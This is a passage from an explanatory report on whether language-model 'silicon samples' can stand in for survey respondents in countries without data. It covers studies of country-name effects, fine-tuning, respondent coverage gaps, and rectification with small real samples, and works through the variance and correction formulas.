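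The language test left out the countries where simulation is probably hardest. It covered eight languages, including Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese, but not Arabic, Hindi or Indonesian. With no country named, DeepSeek-R1 had an error of about 21 for both Egypt and Myanmar, neither of which was in the language test, compared with 10 for the United States. Language also can't distinguish between countries that share one, such as Chile and Argentina.

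### What the country's name contributes

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 people in each of 30 countries, using their profiles from the European Social Survey. For each of 42 questions, Wang compared the countries' simulated averages with the real ones. When the model was given only each person's sex and age, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, and a full profile of 20 traits did slightly worse, at 0.44.

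The model was therefore answering from a general impression of each country, which could come from survey results, news or stereotypes. Wang also found that it ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, including one on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of these, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about, but the prompt gave the scale only as digits, without labels. In a follow-up test on 22 questions, labeling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem.

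A simulation can rank countries correctly but still get the percentages wrong. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) makes the same distinction after finding that some simulations of 27 European Union countries kept part of the real variation between them. In Wang's study, a simple average of each country's neighbors, with no language model, ranked countries about as well as the best prompts. The average had a typical error of 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model.

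A company could use neighbors' averages for questions in the World Values Survey. But it would have no data from the neighbors on its own pairs of responses either, so simulation might be the only source of a first guess. Wang's two models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the GPT-5 results suggest that stronger models can do better.

### Training a model to predict countries it has not seen

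In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether simulated respondents can stand in for a missing country. They fine-tuned models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries, then had them predict results for other countries, including eight in Africa. As a check, they repeated the test with random country names in the prompts. The table shows how similar one Llama model's predictions were to the real answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

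| Test in African countries | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country name | Fine-tuned, correct country name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

When the model was given the wrong country name, about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions remained, and more than four-fifths on new ones. The correct name added only 0.055 on familiar questions and 0.032 on new ones. Most of what the model learned was how people in general answer surveys, such as how widely their answers spread across the options. Even after fine-tuning, its predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did.

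This test was also easier than the company's problem. The models learned from 46 countries instead of one, and Cao and colleagues excluded the African countries only from their own fine-tuning. The models had already been pretrained on data that may have included published results of the same survey, and some had also been trained on feedback. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a country is absent from all feedback.

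In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used real data in a simpler way, leaving the language model unchanged and fitting a regression that makes its percentages more realistic. If a model tends to give 60% where the real figure is 25%, the regression lowers such answers. Across 15 models and three surveys, one American and two global, this improved the match with group opinion by 16.3% on average. Describing the group in the prompt did not help consistently.

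As few as one to ten examples were enough, but each example was a whole group's answers to one question, so producing it required a survey. The regression also made the match worse for some groups. Kambhatla and colleagues tested it on new questions, not on new groups, so their result doesn't show that a correction learned in one country works in another.

### Simulated people and real people

A simulation can get every average right and still contain the wrong people. For example, it could have the right numbers of religious people and of supporters of free trade, but combine the two views in ways that few real people do. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this with a *respondent coverage gap*. For each real person, they find the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are most similar, and record the distance between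 the two. They then calculate

coverage gap = D(real to nearest simulated) / D(real to nearest other real)

Each D is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure focuses on the people who are hardest to match. It is a ratio of distances and does not count the people who lack a close match. A second sample of real people scores 1.00. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, so the 95th-percentile distance to the nearest simulated person was 20% to 37% greater than the distance to the nearest other real person.

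All six did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring how one person's answers fit together. Simulating 100 times as many people as there were real respondents reduced the gap but did not close it. Both surveys in this test covered only US residents, and nobody has shown whether the gap is larger elsewhere.

One cause may be that models greatly overstate how well a person's background predicts their opinions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated people, each with a profile copied from a real person in one of 28 countries. Relative to the total variation in real answers, the profiles accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

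*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports the same exaggeration in the US General Social Survey and in World Values Survey data from 63 countries. Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. In the 63-country data, the models predicted individual answers 11 to 22 points less accurately than simple predictors based on real people's demographics and answers.

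If a company trained its model for Indonesia on such data, the model might learn a caricature of Indonesian opinion, with too little disagreement among people of similar backgrounds. This would matter even if the national average were right.

### Rectification

*Rectification* uses a small real sample to correct a large simulated one. The company interviews n people in the missing country and also simulates those same people. The difference between their real and simulated answers shows how far off the simulation is. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the formula as

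estimate = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

The first sum covers N simulated people, and the second covers n different people who gave real answers. A real answer is y, a simulated one is ŷ, and λ sets how much the simulation counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people prefer A. The company then interviews 100 randomly chosen people in the missing country. Of these, 38 prefer A, while 62 of their simulated versions do. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 60% + (38% − 62%) = 36%, which is the true figure in this example.

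The 100 people alone would have given 38%, which is also close. Any random sample is right on average without help from a simulation, so the simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. That depends on how well it predicts individuals. With the best choice of λ and a very large simulation, the variance of the estimate is about

(1 − r²) × Var(y) / n

where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers for the same people. The table shows how many real people would give the same precision without a simulation.

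| Correlation (r) | 100 real people plus simulation are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 101 people |
| 0.28 | 109 people |
| 0.35 | 114 people |
| 0.5 | 133 people |
| 0.9 | 526 people |

Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for their two models. Those figures cover people from 28 countries, so the correlations within a single country would probably be lower. In Wang's small models, the typical correlation within a country was below 0.03. With a correlation of 0.28, the best λ in the example is about 0.27, and the estimate becomes 37.5%, half a point from what the real people said. Keeping λ at 1 would reduce the precision to that of interviewing only 68 people.

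Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on three questions, one about diet and two about economics and politics, using 100 real answers for each. Before correction, estimates from the four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% of the true average. With λ chosen from the data, the error fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%, averaged over the three questions. The largest gain in precision was equivalent to adding 14% more real people, and most gains were much smaller. The best values of λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates relied mainly on the real answers.

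All the participants lived in the United States, and the 100 real answers came from the same population as the simulated ones. The result therefore doesn't show that 100 Americans could correct a simulation of Indonesians. Correcting the overall average can also increase the error for some groups, as it did for women in the diet survey, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### Correcting with home-country answers

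A company with no answers from the missing country might try to correct the simulation with answers from its home country. Suppose its simulated home-country users prefer A 75% of the time, while the real figure is 73%. Subtracting this 2-point error from the missing country's simulated 60% gives 58%, still 22 points above the real figure of 36%. The correction could be especially misleading because home-country feedback may have made the model better at imitating people at home than people abroad.

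*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for when the real sample doesn't match the target population. It combines simulated ratings, a model that predicts people's ratings, and reweighting. Either the prediction model or the weights must be good. In a test using real ratings of harmful conversations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a standard rectification method.

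But Guerdan and colleagues still assume that people with the same recorded traits rate the same content alike. Simulation therefore does not remove the need for conditional similarity. Their test also did not involve a missing country, because the target group had the demographic makeup of the US population.

Even a very small sample of real answers can be more accurate than simulation alone. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey results. Answers from two randomly chosen people were closer to the real average than the simulated data in 60.8% of cases, and samples of 16 were significantly more reliable. Simulation may be more useful before the interviews, when a company has thousands of possible prompts and can ask people about only a few. The company could use simulated answers to look for prompts on which countries might disagree, then put those prompts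 to real people. It should also include a few randomly chosen prompts, because simulation would miss some real disagreements.
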